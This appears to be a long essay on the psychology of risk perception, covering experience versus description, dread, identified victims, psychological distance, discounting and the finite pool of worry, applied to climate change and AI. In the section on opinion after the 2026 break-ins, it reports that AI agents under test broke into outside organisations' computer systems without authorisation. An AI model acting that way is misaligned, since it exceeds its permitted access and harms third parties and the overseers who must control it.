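Hertwig and colleagues concluded that psychology needed two theories of risky choice, one for each kind of decision. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that one would do. They separated three reasons why a rare event might carry too little weight:

1. The person has seen it less often than its true probability implies.
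2. The person misremembers how often it came up.
3. The person remembers correctly but discounts it when choosing.

The first is statistical and would affect any machine that drew so few cards, while the other two are psychological.

Fox and Hadar obtained the original data and compared each choice with the prediction of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, in which small probabilities count for more than they should. Most choices by the people who sampled went against the theory when the predictions used the true probabilities, but most agreed with it when the predictions used the proportions each person had actually seen. Fox and Hadar then repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University, who also estimated the probabilities. The estimates were typically within about six percentage points of what the students had seen, so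 memory was not the problem. Prospect theory correctly predicted 63% of the choices using those estimates, compared with 40% using the true probabilities and the 50% expected from random guessing.

The largest body of evidence supports a view somewhere between the two positions. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, as Fox and Hadar had argued, but some of it remained when sampling error was close to zero. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found instead that the gap reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. The gap is also smaller than the early experiments suggested. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the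 Psychology of Risk*, put the average at 18.7 percentage points when people choose between a risky and a safe option, and at 7 points when both options are risky.

The dispute makes little difference to the prediction for a catastrophe that has never happened, because no one has seen a case, but it matters more for the remedy. If people misjudge the risk only because they have seen too few cases, accurate statistics should correct the error. If they also give experience extra weight, there is some reason to think that it will outweigh the statistics. When experimenters tell people that they can take a sure loss of 1 or a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20, most people at first take the sure loss. After fewer than five rounds of playing and seeing the results, they tend to prefer the gamble, although they still know the odds.

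In *Climate Risk Communication*, Dutt and Gonzalez compared people who read about a climate risk with people who learned about it through experience. Participants could pay a carbon tax of $6 at once, or wait and risk a tax of $18 or $36, with a probability of 20% or 80%, in 10 or 60 years. Forty-three people read these terms, and 44 learned them by clicking on buttons, with one second of delay for each year. Both groups chose to wait more often when the probability was low, but probability had a stronger effect on those who learned by clicking. The size of the later tax and the length of the delay affected only those who read the terms.

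The experiment's minute of waiting is a poor substitute for sixty years. Waiting was also sometimes a reasonable gamble, because participants earned interest while they waited. According to the experiment's figures, waiting left them better off on average in four of the eight problems. The result shows that the difference between experience and description can appear when the subject is climate, but it is weak evidence of whether people who wait are underreacting.

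### An updating rule

Weber's explanation for the effect of experience is that people keep a running impression of each option and adjust it after every outcome, with recent outcomes counting most. A standard way to write this is

V ← V + a(x − V)

V is the person's current estimate of how good or bad the option is, x is the latest outcome, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the latest outcome moves the estimate.

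Suppose a hazard causes a loss of 100 with a probability of 0.01 in each period, so the true average is −1 per period, and suppose a, the weight on the latest outcome, is 0.2. Someone who has never seen the loss estimates 0, and each quiet period leaves that estimate unchanged. When the loss comes, the estimate moves to 0 + 0.2 × (−100 − 0) = −20. Each quiet period after that multiplies it by 0.8, so it is about −2.1 after ten quiet periods and −0.9 after fourteen, which understates the true average loss.

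Over the long run, the estimate averages exactly −1, so the rule has no overall bias, but the estimate is rarely near that average. The loss comes about once in a hundred periods, and the estimate is too severe for only about fourteen periods afterward. The person therefore worries too little roughly 87% of the time and, for a short while after a loss, up to twenty times too much. With a smaller value of a, the person reacts less to each loss but remembers it longer. If a is 0.05, the estimate falls only to −5 and takes 32 quiet periods to get back above −1.

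The rule is only an illustration. Weber and colleagues fitted their card data with a related model, in which outcomes change the tendency to choose a deck rather than the estimate of its value. That model predicted that 51% of students would take the sure $9, but 24% did. They lowered the prediction to 34% by assuming that students who never saw a zero would always pick the deck with the tens.

When harm worsens steadily, V lags behind it by a fixed amount, as the moving baseline does. With a at 0.2, the delay is four periods. Experience is therefore a bad guide to rare disasters but a fairly good guide to how bad a steady trend is now. In the case of climate, people should register the hotter summers they have already had within a few years. They will miss the flood that has not reached their town and whatever warming does later, because the rule has no term for future harm.

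### After the storm

The rule predicts that concern will be too low before a disaster, jump too high just after it, and then fade. Weber adds that a disaster will raise concern only if people see it as a result of global warming. A farmer who sees a drought as ordinary weather has no reason to change his view of the climate.

Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor (2016), in *Extreme Weather Events and Climate Change Concern*, matched American survey answers to records of heat, drought, floods and hurricanes near where each person lived. People who had recently been through more extreme weather were somewhat more concerned about climate change. Extreme weather from longer ago made no difference. This is good evidence that the effect of experience fades, but the increase in concern was modest, far smaller than the change from 0 to −20.

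Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 papers in *How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?* and found mixed results, with some support for a weak effect of local temperature and extreme weather on climate opinion. The papers measured weather and opinion in so many ways that they were hard to compare.

Weber's condition may explain much of the weakness. Someone who rejects the science can live through a hurricane without connecting it to carbon dioxide, and someone who was already very worried has little room to become more so. Gallup's measure of national worry fell between March 2006, seven months after Hurricane Katrina, and 2011. The rule predicts this decline, but a deep recession and a bitter fight over climate legislation during those years could also have contributed.

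Nobody has tested the middle part of the prediction, that concern after a disaster is too high, because that would require knowing the right amount of concern. The length of a "period" is also unspecified. Fourteen periods last about three months if people update every week, and fourteen years if they update every year. A researcher who doesn't choose the length in advance can fit the rule to almost any pattern of fading concern.

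Hertwig and Wulff describe two cases from South Korea that support the rule and also show its limits. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, none of which hurt anyone in the South, and a visitor to Seoul found the hotel guests calmly eating breakfast after one of them. In 2015, South Korean authorities mishandled an outbreak of MERS, a dangerous respiratory virus. When Covid-19 arrived five years later, South Koreans responded quickly and forcefully while most other countries hesitated. By then the fear of 2015 had presumably worn off for most people, but the preparations officials made while it was fresh probably lasted, and the rule doesn't account for those.

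### Dread and the unknown

Weber's argument about description rests on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic. He and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many characteristics, such as whether a hazard is new, whether it can kill many people at once and whether those exposed to it have any control. Ratings on different characteristics tended to be correlated. In Slovic's best-known analysis, of 81 hazards and 15 characteristics, two dimensions summarise most of the correlation.

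*Dread risk* is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic, such as nuclear fallout, reactor accidents and nerve gas. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood and hard to detect. Radiation and many chemicals score high on unknown risk because they can kill people who never knew they were exposed. Genetic engineering scored high because nobody could yet foresee its consequences. Weber treats dread as the dimension that triggers alarm.

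Weber expects people who think of climate change as a gradual shift in averages to feel little dread. The change looks familiar, since everyone knows what a warm day is like, and it looks controllable, since anyone who finds Miami too hot can move to Vancouver. Weber admits that some of this control may be an illusion. The only features that seem likely to frighten anyone are the possibility of rapid, catastrophic change and the worldwide harm to later generations.

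This is Weber's interpretation of Slovic's map, not a survey result. It is plausible for a comfortable American in 2006, but less plausible for a farmer who can't sell his land. It also implies that the same warming can sound mild or terrifying depending on how it is described. Weber cites research in which reports of "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used the illness's scientific name.

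By Weber's reasoning, gradual and sudden AI risk should score differently on dread and unknown risk. Gradual AI risk resembles gradual warming because the software is familiar, each change is small, and people feel they can always close the program. An applicant who loses a disability benefit to a bad automated decision may never find out why, which would raise the score for unknown risk, but one lost benefit does not look like a catastrophe. Sudden AI risk is high on both almost by definition, since it involves a new and opaque technology that nobody can control.

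There is little direct evidence of how much dread AI developments inspire. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) is in Slovic's tradition, but its participants rated how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable various developments were, which can't establish how much they dreaded them. The 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each judged a random 15 of 71 scenarios, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

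That is the opposite of climate change, where scientists are more worried than the public. It is more like nuclear power, which has long frightened laypeople more than engineers. Weber attributes this to familiarity, since daily exposure to a hazard makes it seem less risky. People who work with AI every day may likewise be calm partly because their experience has been uneventful, though they may also know more.

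Newspapers probably add to the public's dread. Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis of headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT, which found that the press often presents AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control. These traits are close to the ones that define Slovic's two dimensions, and a reader who learns about AI risk mainly from such stories will think of the sudden kind of risk.

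### Everyday use of AI

Most people now have some experience of AI as well. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and gets a decent one has had a harmless experience with AI, and heavy users have dozens a day. If people update their sense of risk from such experiences, their worry should fall towards zero, and public concern should fall as more people use AI.

Americans' concern about AI has stayed about the same since 2023, despite millions of harmless encounters with it. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and was still 50% in 2025, according to Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT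 roughly doubled, to 34%.

The averages could hide users who became calmer while everyone else became more worried. Research on individuals is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in it. Harmless encounters with AI also can't reassure people who don't notice them, and Brauner and colleagues note a 2023 Pew finding that few Americans could reliably recognise AI in everyday situations.

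Even where everyday use reassures people, it is poor evidence about the most serious risks. The students in Ohio drew every card from the same deck, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so people can learn little from a thousand safe conversations with last year's model about what a more capable one will do. They can learn even less about gradual AI risk, because that harm comes from millions of people relying on the system at once. A clerk in the benefits office can find every draft she checks acceptable while the office loses the ability to work without the software.

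### Opinion before and after the 2026 break-ins

Many Americans say they take the gravest AI risks seriously when asked. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed that the world should make it a priority to keep AI from wiping out humanity, as it does with nuclear war and pandemics. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. But respondents could agree without giving up anything else. Brauner and colleagues report from earlier surveys that extinction is not a prominent concern for most people, who worry more about concrete matters such as losing their jobs. As in the climate polls, people seem to be concerned about AI risk without making it a priority.

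*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested how far description alone can change people's views. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. In polls before and after the event, the audience estimated the risk.

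Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming companies develop AI largely without outside interference, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The largest shift was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

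An hour of argument therefore changed the answers people gave immediately afterwards, but there was no later follow-up. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk about the end of humanity, and had just heard from one of the survey's two authors when they answered the second time. The survey also asked for probabilities, and Weber argues that a person can raise a probability without feeling more afraid.

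In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. These incidents are the nearest thing so far to experiencing the rare bad outcome, but only the staff who dealt with the intrusions experienced them directly. Almost everyone else read about them. Hertwig and Wulff leave open how far second-hand experience works like direct experience. If it works only weakly, the incidents had to frighten people through dread. They had one of its two ingredients, since the agents entered systems without authorisation, but lacked the other, because no catastrophe followed.

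All the polls described here came before the break-ins, so they can't show whether the break-ins raised concern. That would require asking comparable samples the same question before July, soon afterwards, and again after a long period without incidents. No such period had occurred by early October, because developers disclosed further incidents in September. With a = 0.2, the alarm from a single incident in mid-July would wear off by late October if people update weekly, but would last until 2040 if they update yearly.

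## Statistical victims, distant victims and delayed harm

Another common explanation for the weak response to climate change is that its victims seem faceless, far away and mostly not yet born. This explanation combines three separate claims: that people care less about statistical victims, whom they know only as part of a number, than about identified individuals; that they care less about victims who seem distant; and that they care less about harm that comes later.

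Each claim could be true without the others. A hungry child in Malawi whose photograph appears in a charity's letter is identified but far away. The people who will die on your county's roads next year are nearby but statistical, because nobody yet knows who they will be. If you smoke, the cancer you may get at seventy is a delayed harm, but to you its victim is neither statistical nor distant. Someone who drowns in a flood in Bangladesh in 2070 is a statistical and distant victim of a delayed harm, so indifference to that death does not show which of the three causes it.

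### One girl and three million children

In 1987 the American public gave more than $700,000 to a small child who had fallen down a well in Texas. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested whether people give more to one identified victim than to many statistical ones. They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of a little girl and a few lines about her. Others gave figures, such as the more than three million children in Malawi affected by food shortages. In the first experiment, with 121 people, those who read about the girl gave an average of $2.83, and those who read the figures gave $1.17.

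Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about this tendency. They gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 to the statistical victims, so the lesson made their giving more consistent by making them less generous to the girl. In a later experiment with 159 people, adding statistics to the girl's letter similarly reduced donations. People gave $2.38 after reading about the girl alone, $1.43 when the letter included the statistics, and $1.14 after reading the statistics alone.

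Small and colleagues explain this with the two ways of processing risk that Weber also relies on. In their account, people feel sympathy for the girl quickly and automatically, and calculation dampens it. People feel little sympathy in response to the figures to begin with, so calculation makes no difference there. In another experiment, people who had just solved arithmetic problems gave the girl less than people who had just described their feelings, but neither exercise changed what people gave to the statistical victims.

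In the first experiment, participants' ratings of how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt did not differ reliably between the girl and the figures, which doesn't fit this account well. A simpler explanation is that $5 looks useful to one girl but useless to three million children. Small and colleagues accept that this contributes, but it can't easily explain why doing a few unrelated arithmetic problems made people give the girl less.

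Even identification much weaker than a photograph can increase giving. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, asked people to donate towards a house for a needy family. Some read that the charity had already selected the family, and others read that it would select the family later. Nobody learned which family it was, but people gave more when the charity had already selected it.

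### What the replications found

In the first Pennsylvania experiment, the kind of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations (a partial eta squared of .06). Later estimates are far smaller. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and giving help (95% confidence interval .003 to .10), which accounts for 0.25% of the variation. The correlation was .10 for a single identified victim and slightly negative for an identified group.

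Maier and colleagues then tried to replicate the Pennsylvania result in 2023 and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with a partial eta squared of .000 and a 95% confidence interval that ends at .003. That upper limit is a twentieth of the original effect. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier meta-analysis and found moderate evidence of publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. After correcting for it, they put the correlation at .002.

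Another team repeated an experiment by Kogut and Ritov with 1,835 Americans. Participants read about either one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and pictures, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither the identifying details nor the number of children made a detectable difference. However, *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 people, found that people responded less strongly to larger groups of victims.

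A name and a picture therefore probably have little effect on someone who is already reading about a cause. But everyone in these experiments was given a letter or a description to read. The child in the well had two days of news coverage, and few of the people who sent money would otherwise have been thinking about children in wells. Identified victims may matter mainly because they give newspapers a story to print, a possibility the failed replications did not test.

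### Why climate deaths are statistical

People who die in a heatwave have names, families and death certificates, so it may seem odd to call them statistical. Suppose that a heatwave kills 1,000 people in a city, and that the same week of weather would have killed 600 without global warming. Climate change has killed 400 people, but nobody can say which 400. Each of the dead might have been among the 600. The city can publish a list of the people killed by the heat, but it can't publish a list of those killed by climate change. (Estimating the 600 is a separate problem of attributing harm to a cause.)

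This case lies between the two that Small and Loewenstein studied. The 400 are already determined, like the family the charity had selected, but no investigation will reveal who they were. The people whom warming will kill in 2070 are not yet determined. If the 2003 result holds up, past climate deaths should move people somewhat more than future ones, but less than the death of an identified victim.

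### Four kinds of distance

Psychological distance is how far off an event seems in time, place, social closeness and likelihood. A flood is distant in all four ways if it is uncertain and would happen decades from now, on another continent, to people unlike oneself. Time also matters for discounting, which concerns how much people would give up to prevent an event rather than how they picture it.

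The main theory of how distance affects people's thinking is construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. It holds that people picture distant events abstractly and close ones concretely. In Weber's example, an invitation to speak at a conference in two years' time is an abstract honour, while the same trip next Monday means packing and airports. Coastal flooding in thirty or fifty years is similarly abstract, while a hurricane due tomorrow is concrete. Abstract pictures mostly lack the emotional associations that concrete ones carry. Weber concludes that people feel the concrete, immediate cost of cutting emissions much more strongly than the harm the cuts would prevent.

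If that is right, making climate change seem closer should raise concern. Many campaigners have tried this, and the Australian Psychological Society advises communicators to stress local effects, such as the growing number of extremely hot days in a town. But construal level theory does not clearly predict that this will work. According to *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, the theory implies that distance changes how people reach a decision, not how willing they are to act. In the paper's two experiments, people who thought about climate change as distant relied more on how sceptical they were about it, while those who thought about it as close relied more on fear. Making it seem closer might therefore win over sceptics who are afraid of effects such as floods, but lose some support from believers who don't feel at risk.

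### Whether climate change seems distant

The assumption that people see climate change as distant may be wrong. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the evidence and finds little support for treating perceived distance as a major barrier to action. It draws on 27 opinion polls, some covering more than 100,000 people in 121 countries. Most respondents thought that climate change was happening now or would happen soon, and that it would affect the area where they lived. As early as 1997, almost half of Americans thought that climate change had begun.

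The review also covered 26 studies of whether people who see climate change as distant do less about it. Only nine found that they do, according to *Most people feel 'psychologically close' to climate change, find researchers* (2023), a news release from the journal's publisher. Some found the reverse, with people more willing to act when they thought of harm to faraway places. Of 30 experiments that tried to make climate change seem closer, 25 did not demonstrably increase action.

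These counts give small studies, which can miss a real effect, the same weight as large ones. An experiment also can't show whether distance matters unless it changes how distant climate change feels to people, which is difficult. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, in *Whose house is on fire*, tried to make climate change feel closer in time and in social terms, but people's sense of its distance responded inconsistently. Some of the 25 failures may therefore mean that the experiment didn't change that feeling, rather than that distance is unimportant. The distinction matters little to campaigners, because a message that doesn't make climate change feel closer is no use to them either.

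The polls are also consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that people can believe climate change has reached their town and still expect it to do them little harm. Gallup's 2026 figures fit this, since more Americans said the effects had begun than expected a serious threat to themselves in their lifetime. People who hold both beliefs do not see climate change as distant in time or place, but they may think a disaster is unlikely, which is the fourth kind of distance, or expect the harm to be mild.

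In the UNSW commentary *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the psychologist Ben Newell doubts that it helps to explain Australians' growing concern about climate change as a fall in psychological distance. The share who were very concerned rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, almost certainly in part because of the bushfires of 2019–20. Newell also thinks it can be harmful to keep saying that most people see climate change as remote, because anyone who believes this about their neighbours may see little point in acting alone. He would rather campaigns convinced people that they can do something and that it will work.

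Distance may matter more when victims are anonymous. In one set of three donation studies, people were less willing to help distant victims than close ones only when the victims were unidentified. Most climate victims are unidentified, but the effect of identification has replicated poorly, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Two ways to discount the future

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. The standard method in economics is exponential. With an annual rate r, a harm of size A that is t years away has a present value of

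V = A / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm of 100 counts as 86 today if it is five years away and 23 if it is fifty years away. Each extra year of delay reduces this value by about 2.9%, however distant the harm already is.

People do not behave like this. Weber reports that they discount sharply between now and a year from now, but much less between five years from now and six. A hyperbolic formula describes that pattern better:

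V = A / (1 + kt)

The constant k determines how steep the discounting is. With k at 0.25, the first year of delay reduces the value by 20%, and the fifty-first reduces the remaining value by less than 2%.

| Years until a harm of 100 | Exponential, 3% a year | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 80 |
| 5 | 86 | 44 |
| 10 | 74 | 29 |
| 50 | 23 | 7 |
| 150 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The value of k is only illustrative, and a different one would change the right-hand column a good deal. The hyperbolic discounter here gives less weight than the exponential one to harm within about 115 years, and more weight to later harm, because the hyperbolic curve flattens out. Hyperbolic discounting is therefore a poor explanation of indifference to the twenty-third century, but a better one of reluctance to pay for benefits in the 2030s.

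Hyperbolic discounting also makes people change their minds as a date approaches. Suppose a town can prevent flood damage of 100 by spending 60 on a sea wall five years beforehand. When the bill is still ten years away, the hyperbolic formula values it at 17 and the damage at 21, so the town resolves to build the wall. When the bill comes due, it counts in full at 60, but the damage, still five years away, is valued at only 44, so the town decides against the wall. An exponential discounter at 3% would choose to build it both times. The town's reversal closely resembles what a government does when it announces deep cuts in emissions for a distant year and then postpones them, although a government may also do that because its voters or industries object.

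Weber warns that hyperbolic discounting is "mostly a restatement of the phenomenon, rather than an explanation". The formula describes how steeply people discount, but not why. One proposed cause is that separate systems in the brain handle immediate and delayed rewards. Another, from construal level theory, is that people care less about later harms because they picture them more abstractly. Either formula is also hard to apply to climate change. Someone who prefers $10 today to $12 next month is choosing between two benefits to themselves, but most of the people whom warming will harm in 2075 are not those who would pay to prevent it, so reluctance to pay may reflect ordinary selfishness rather than impatience.

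### When discounting is reasonable

A government may discount future harm deliberately and for good reasons. If money earns 3% a year after inflation, $23 invested today will grow to about $100 in fifty years. Spending $50 now to prevent $100 of damage then would be wasteful, because investing the $50 would cover the damage twice over. If people will be richer in fifty years, there is also a case for letting them bear more of the cost.

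This reasoning works for damage that money can repair, but it does not imply that a death in fifty years matters less than a quarter as much as a death today. It also assumes that someone will set the money aside and that society will still be able to use it. The second assumption is doubtful for a catastrophe that may be irreversible.

The choice of discount rate also makes a large difference over long periods. A harm of 100 in fifty years is worth 61 today at 1% a year and 9 at 5%. The 9 is close to the 7 given by the hyperbolic formula. Low spending on a distant harm therefore doesn't prove bias, because someone who consistently applies a high rate would spend just as little. Changing one's mind as the date approaches is better evidence of bias, because someone who discounts at a constant rate would do so only if the facts changed.

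### AI harms with and without victims

Some present AI harms have identifiable victims. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, both died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots, and Raine's death led to a lawsuit. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined worldwide Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped when the press covered these deaths. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero, even during the 2023 government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and rose only in late August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news.

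An experiment with charity letters can't capture this kind of effect, in which a single case draws attention to a whole subject. But the evidence is thin. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and do not show lasting engagement, and a search for "AI regulation" may come from a worried parent or from a student writing an essay.

Gradual AI risk may have no such victims. In the benefits office described earlier, an applicant who loses a benefit through a bad automated decision is a victim, and a lawyer who obtained the file could identify her. But the office's lost ability to work without the software harms everyone who depends on the office, and most of them will get the right decision and notice nothing. Climate change kills particular people, even if nobody can tell which. A slow loss of human influence over institutions might never produce a death or a lawsuit,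 so the press would have no victim to report on.

AI seems close in place and time. The software is on people's phones and in their children's bedrooms, and many forecasts put serious harm within the lifetime of those who would have to act. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both the public and experts consider catastrophic outcomes unlikely, although about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. They add that nobody has experienced anything comparable to a takeover by machines. If the climate research is a guide, making the risk feel closer will not reliably make people act.

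Discounting applies differently to AI because the delays may be shorter. A harm of 100 that is five years away is worth 86 at a 3% discount rate, 78 at 5% and 44 under the hyperbolic formula. If serious harm from AI is that close, deliberate discounting gives a government little reason to wait, though it may still wait out of habit. A harm of 100 from gradual AI risk that is twenty years away is worth 55 at 3% and 17 under the hyperbolic formula, and a reasonable person could give some weight to that delay.

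The sea wall example has a parallel in AI. A developer that promises to pause once its models reach some level of ability has agreed to a future sacrifice. Under hyperbolic discounting, the promise will look worse to the developer as that level gets closer, even if the developer has learned nothing new about the danger.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings about AI people respond to. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This technique, called maximum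 difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, and most consistently. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it placed fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so sampling error probably had little effect on how the messages ranked. The ranking of the themes is less certain because each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the average for its theme. Three different messages about extinction might have scored better or worse than the ones tested.

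The method also yields only relative scores. The ranking could have been the same if every message would have led thousands of people to contact their representatives, or if none would have led anyone to do so. The researchers did not observe whether anybody signed or wrote anything, and they had no comparison group that saw no message. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a reason to doubt that the winning theme would produce the most petitions.

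*From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the three organisations behind the study, presents the test as validating the argument that people respond to close, everyday harms and not to remote ones. The results support this only in part. Inequality and mental health are everyday matters, but people tended to pick messages about them as the least persuasive. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which few Americans have encountered in daily life, did moderately well. The themes also differ in how likely people think the harm is, how much it was in the news that month and whether people regard it as the government's business. A test of distance would have to describe the same harm to some people as near and to others as far away.

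Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to get rules that also guard against catastrophe, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for harm. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda. They concede that the effort could achieve only something shallow, such as an age limit for chatbots. Even the better rules would suit some dangers more than others. An audit of how a chatbot talks to teenagers might also catch a model that could help someone build a weapon, if the auditors looked for it. But it would not reveal that a benefits office could no longer function without its software, because testing the model doesn't show how the office depends on it.

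## Whether worry about one risk drives out worry about another

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a campaign that starts with jobs and children, which depends on people still being able to worry about catastrophe as well. Weber doubted that they could, warning in 2006 that making people more worried about the climate could make them less worried about something else. She advised scientists and policymakers to decide which set of risks they wanted the public to keep in mind. A limit on worry would also help explain why concern about the climate stayed low for so long, since a slow danger nearly always competes with a faster one for attention.

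### Worry, attention and spreading fear

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that more worry about one threat leaves less worry for others. In its strictest form, each person has a fixed total:

W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ = C

Each W is the person's worry about one threat, and C is the size of the pool. If worry about a war goes up by two points, worries about everything else must fall by a total of two points. Psychologists usually mean only that other worries tend to fall when a new one arrives.

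The related "finite pool of attention" hypothesis holds that threats compete for attention rather than worry. During a war, someone may stop reading and talking about the climate but remain as worried about it as before. A third view, affect generalisation, holds that worry about one risk increases worry about others. Johnson and Tversky found in 1983 that people who had read about one cause of death also judged unrelated risks to be greater.

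The three views make different predictions about what happens to climate change when another threat arrives:

| Hypothesis | Attention to climate | Worry about climate |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | No clear prediction | Falls |
| Finite pool of attention | Falls | No clear prediction |
| Affect generalisation | No clear prediction | Rises |

The attention hypothesis is compatible with either of the other two hypotheses, so even if fewer people talk about the climate, that does not show that anyone has become less worried about it.

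### Fourteen farmers

Weber took the idea from the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who in 1991 studied whether people would rather have two bad events on the same day or on different days. People generally preferred to have losses on different days, and Linville and Fischer suggested that coping with a loss uses up a resource that takes time to renew. Their finding concerns setbacks in a person's own life, and applying it to worry about public dangers is a large extrapolation.

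Hansen, Marx and Weber studied this in 2004 with a group of Argentine farmers. The farmers planned a season's crops in two scenarios and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the price of supplies and the price of crops. The second scenario included a seasonal forecast of a bad La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern. The forecast raised the farmers' worry about the climate, and their worry about politics fell, although nothing about Argentine politics had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47).

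*Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) calls this the only empirical test of the hypothesis in a climate setting before the pandemic, and notes that it had 14 participants. With so few, a correlation of −0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.81 to 0.04, so the true correlation could be zero.

Even with 14,000 farmers, the correlation would be weak evidence, because it compares different people and the hypothesis is about changes within one person. Suppose Ana, who is anxious by temperament, has a fixed total of 16 points of worry, and Luis, who is calm, has a fixed total of 4. Each splits the points evenly between politics and the weather, so Ana rates both worries 8 and Luis rates both 2. If a bad forecast makes either of them a point more worried about the weather, that person's worry about politics drops by a point. But a researcher who compared Ana with Luis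 would find that the person more worried about politics is also more worried about the weather, and might conclude that worry about one risk increases worry about the other.

A negative correlation between two worries does not show that one drives out the other. A farmer with irrigated fields and a large tax bill may worry about the government, while a neighbour with dry fields and a small tax bill worries about rain. Their ratings are negatively correlated because their circumstances differ, though neither has reached a limit on how much they can worry. A new tax would not make the neighbour any calmer about drought.

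A proper test therefore has to follow the same people while a new threat arrives. The fall in the farmers' political worry is closer to that kind of evidence than the correlations are. But the forecast came in the second scenario, so some of the fall could be due to answering the same questions twice.

Other early evidence came from national events. Weber thought that Americans' fear of terrorism after September 2001 had lowered their concern about the environment and civil liberties. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, during the financial crisis, though Ekinci and Van Lange point out that politicians were also changing what they said about the climate then. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, people became more anxious about those hazards and less anxious about global warming and chemical additives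 in food. A change in climate politics can't explain the drop in anxiety about additives.

### The pandemic as a test

Covid-19 gave psychologists a far better test because it was new and frightening and reached almost everyone within weeks, and some research teams had already asked people about climate change before it began.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 2,777 people in Britain in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of the four questions about how serious climate change was, the answers had not detectably changed. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. They had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Asked which was the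 bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19, but they were about evenly divided on which was the bigger threat to the UK's future.

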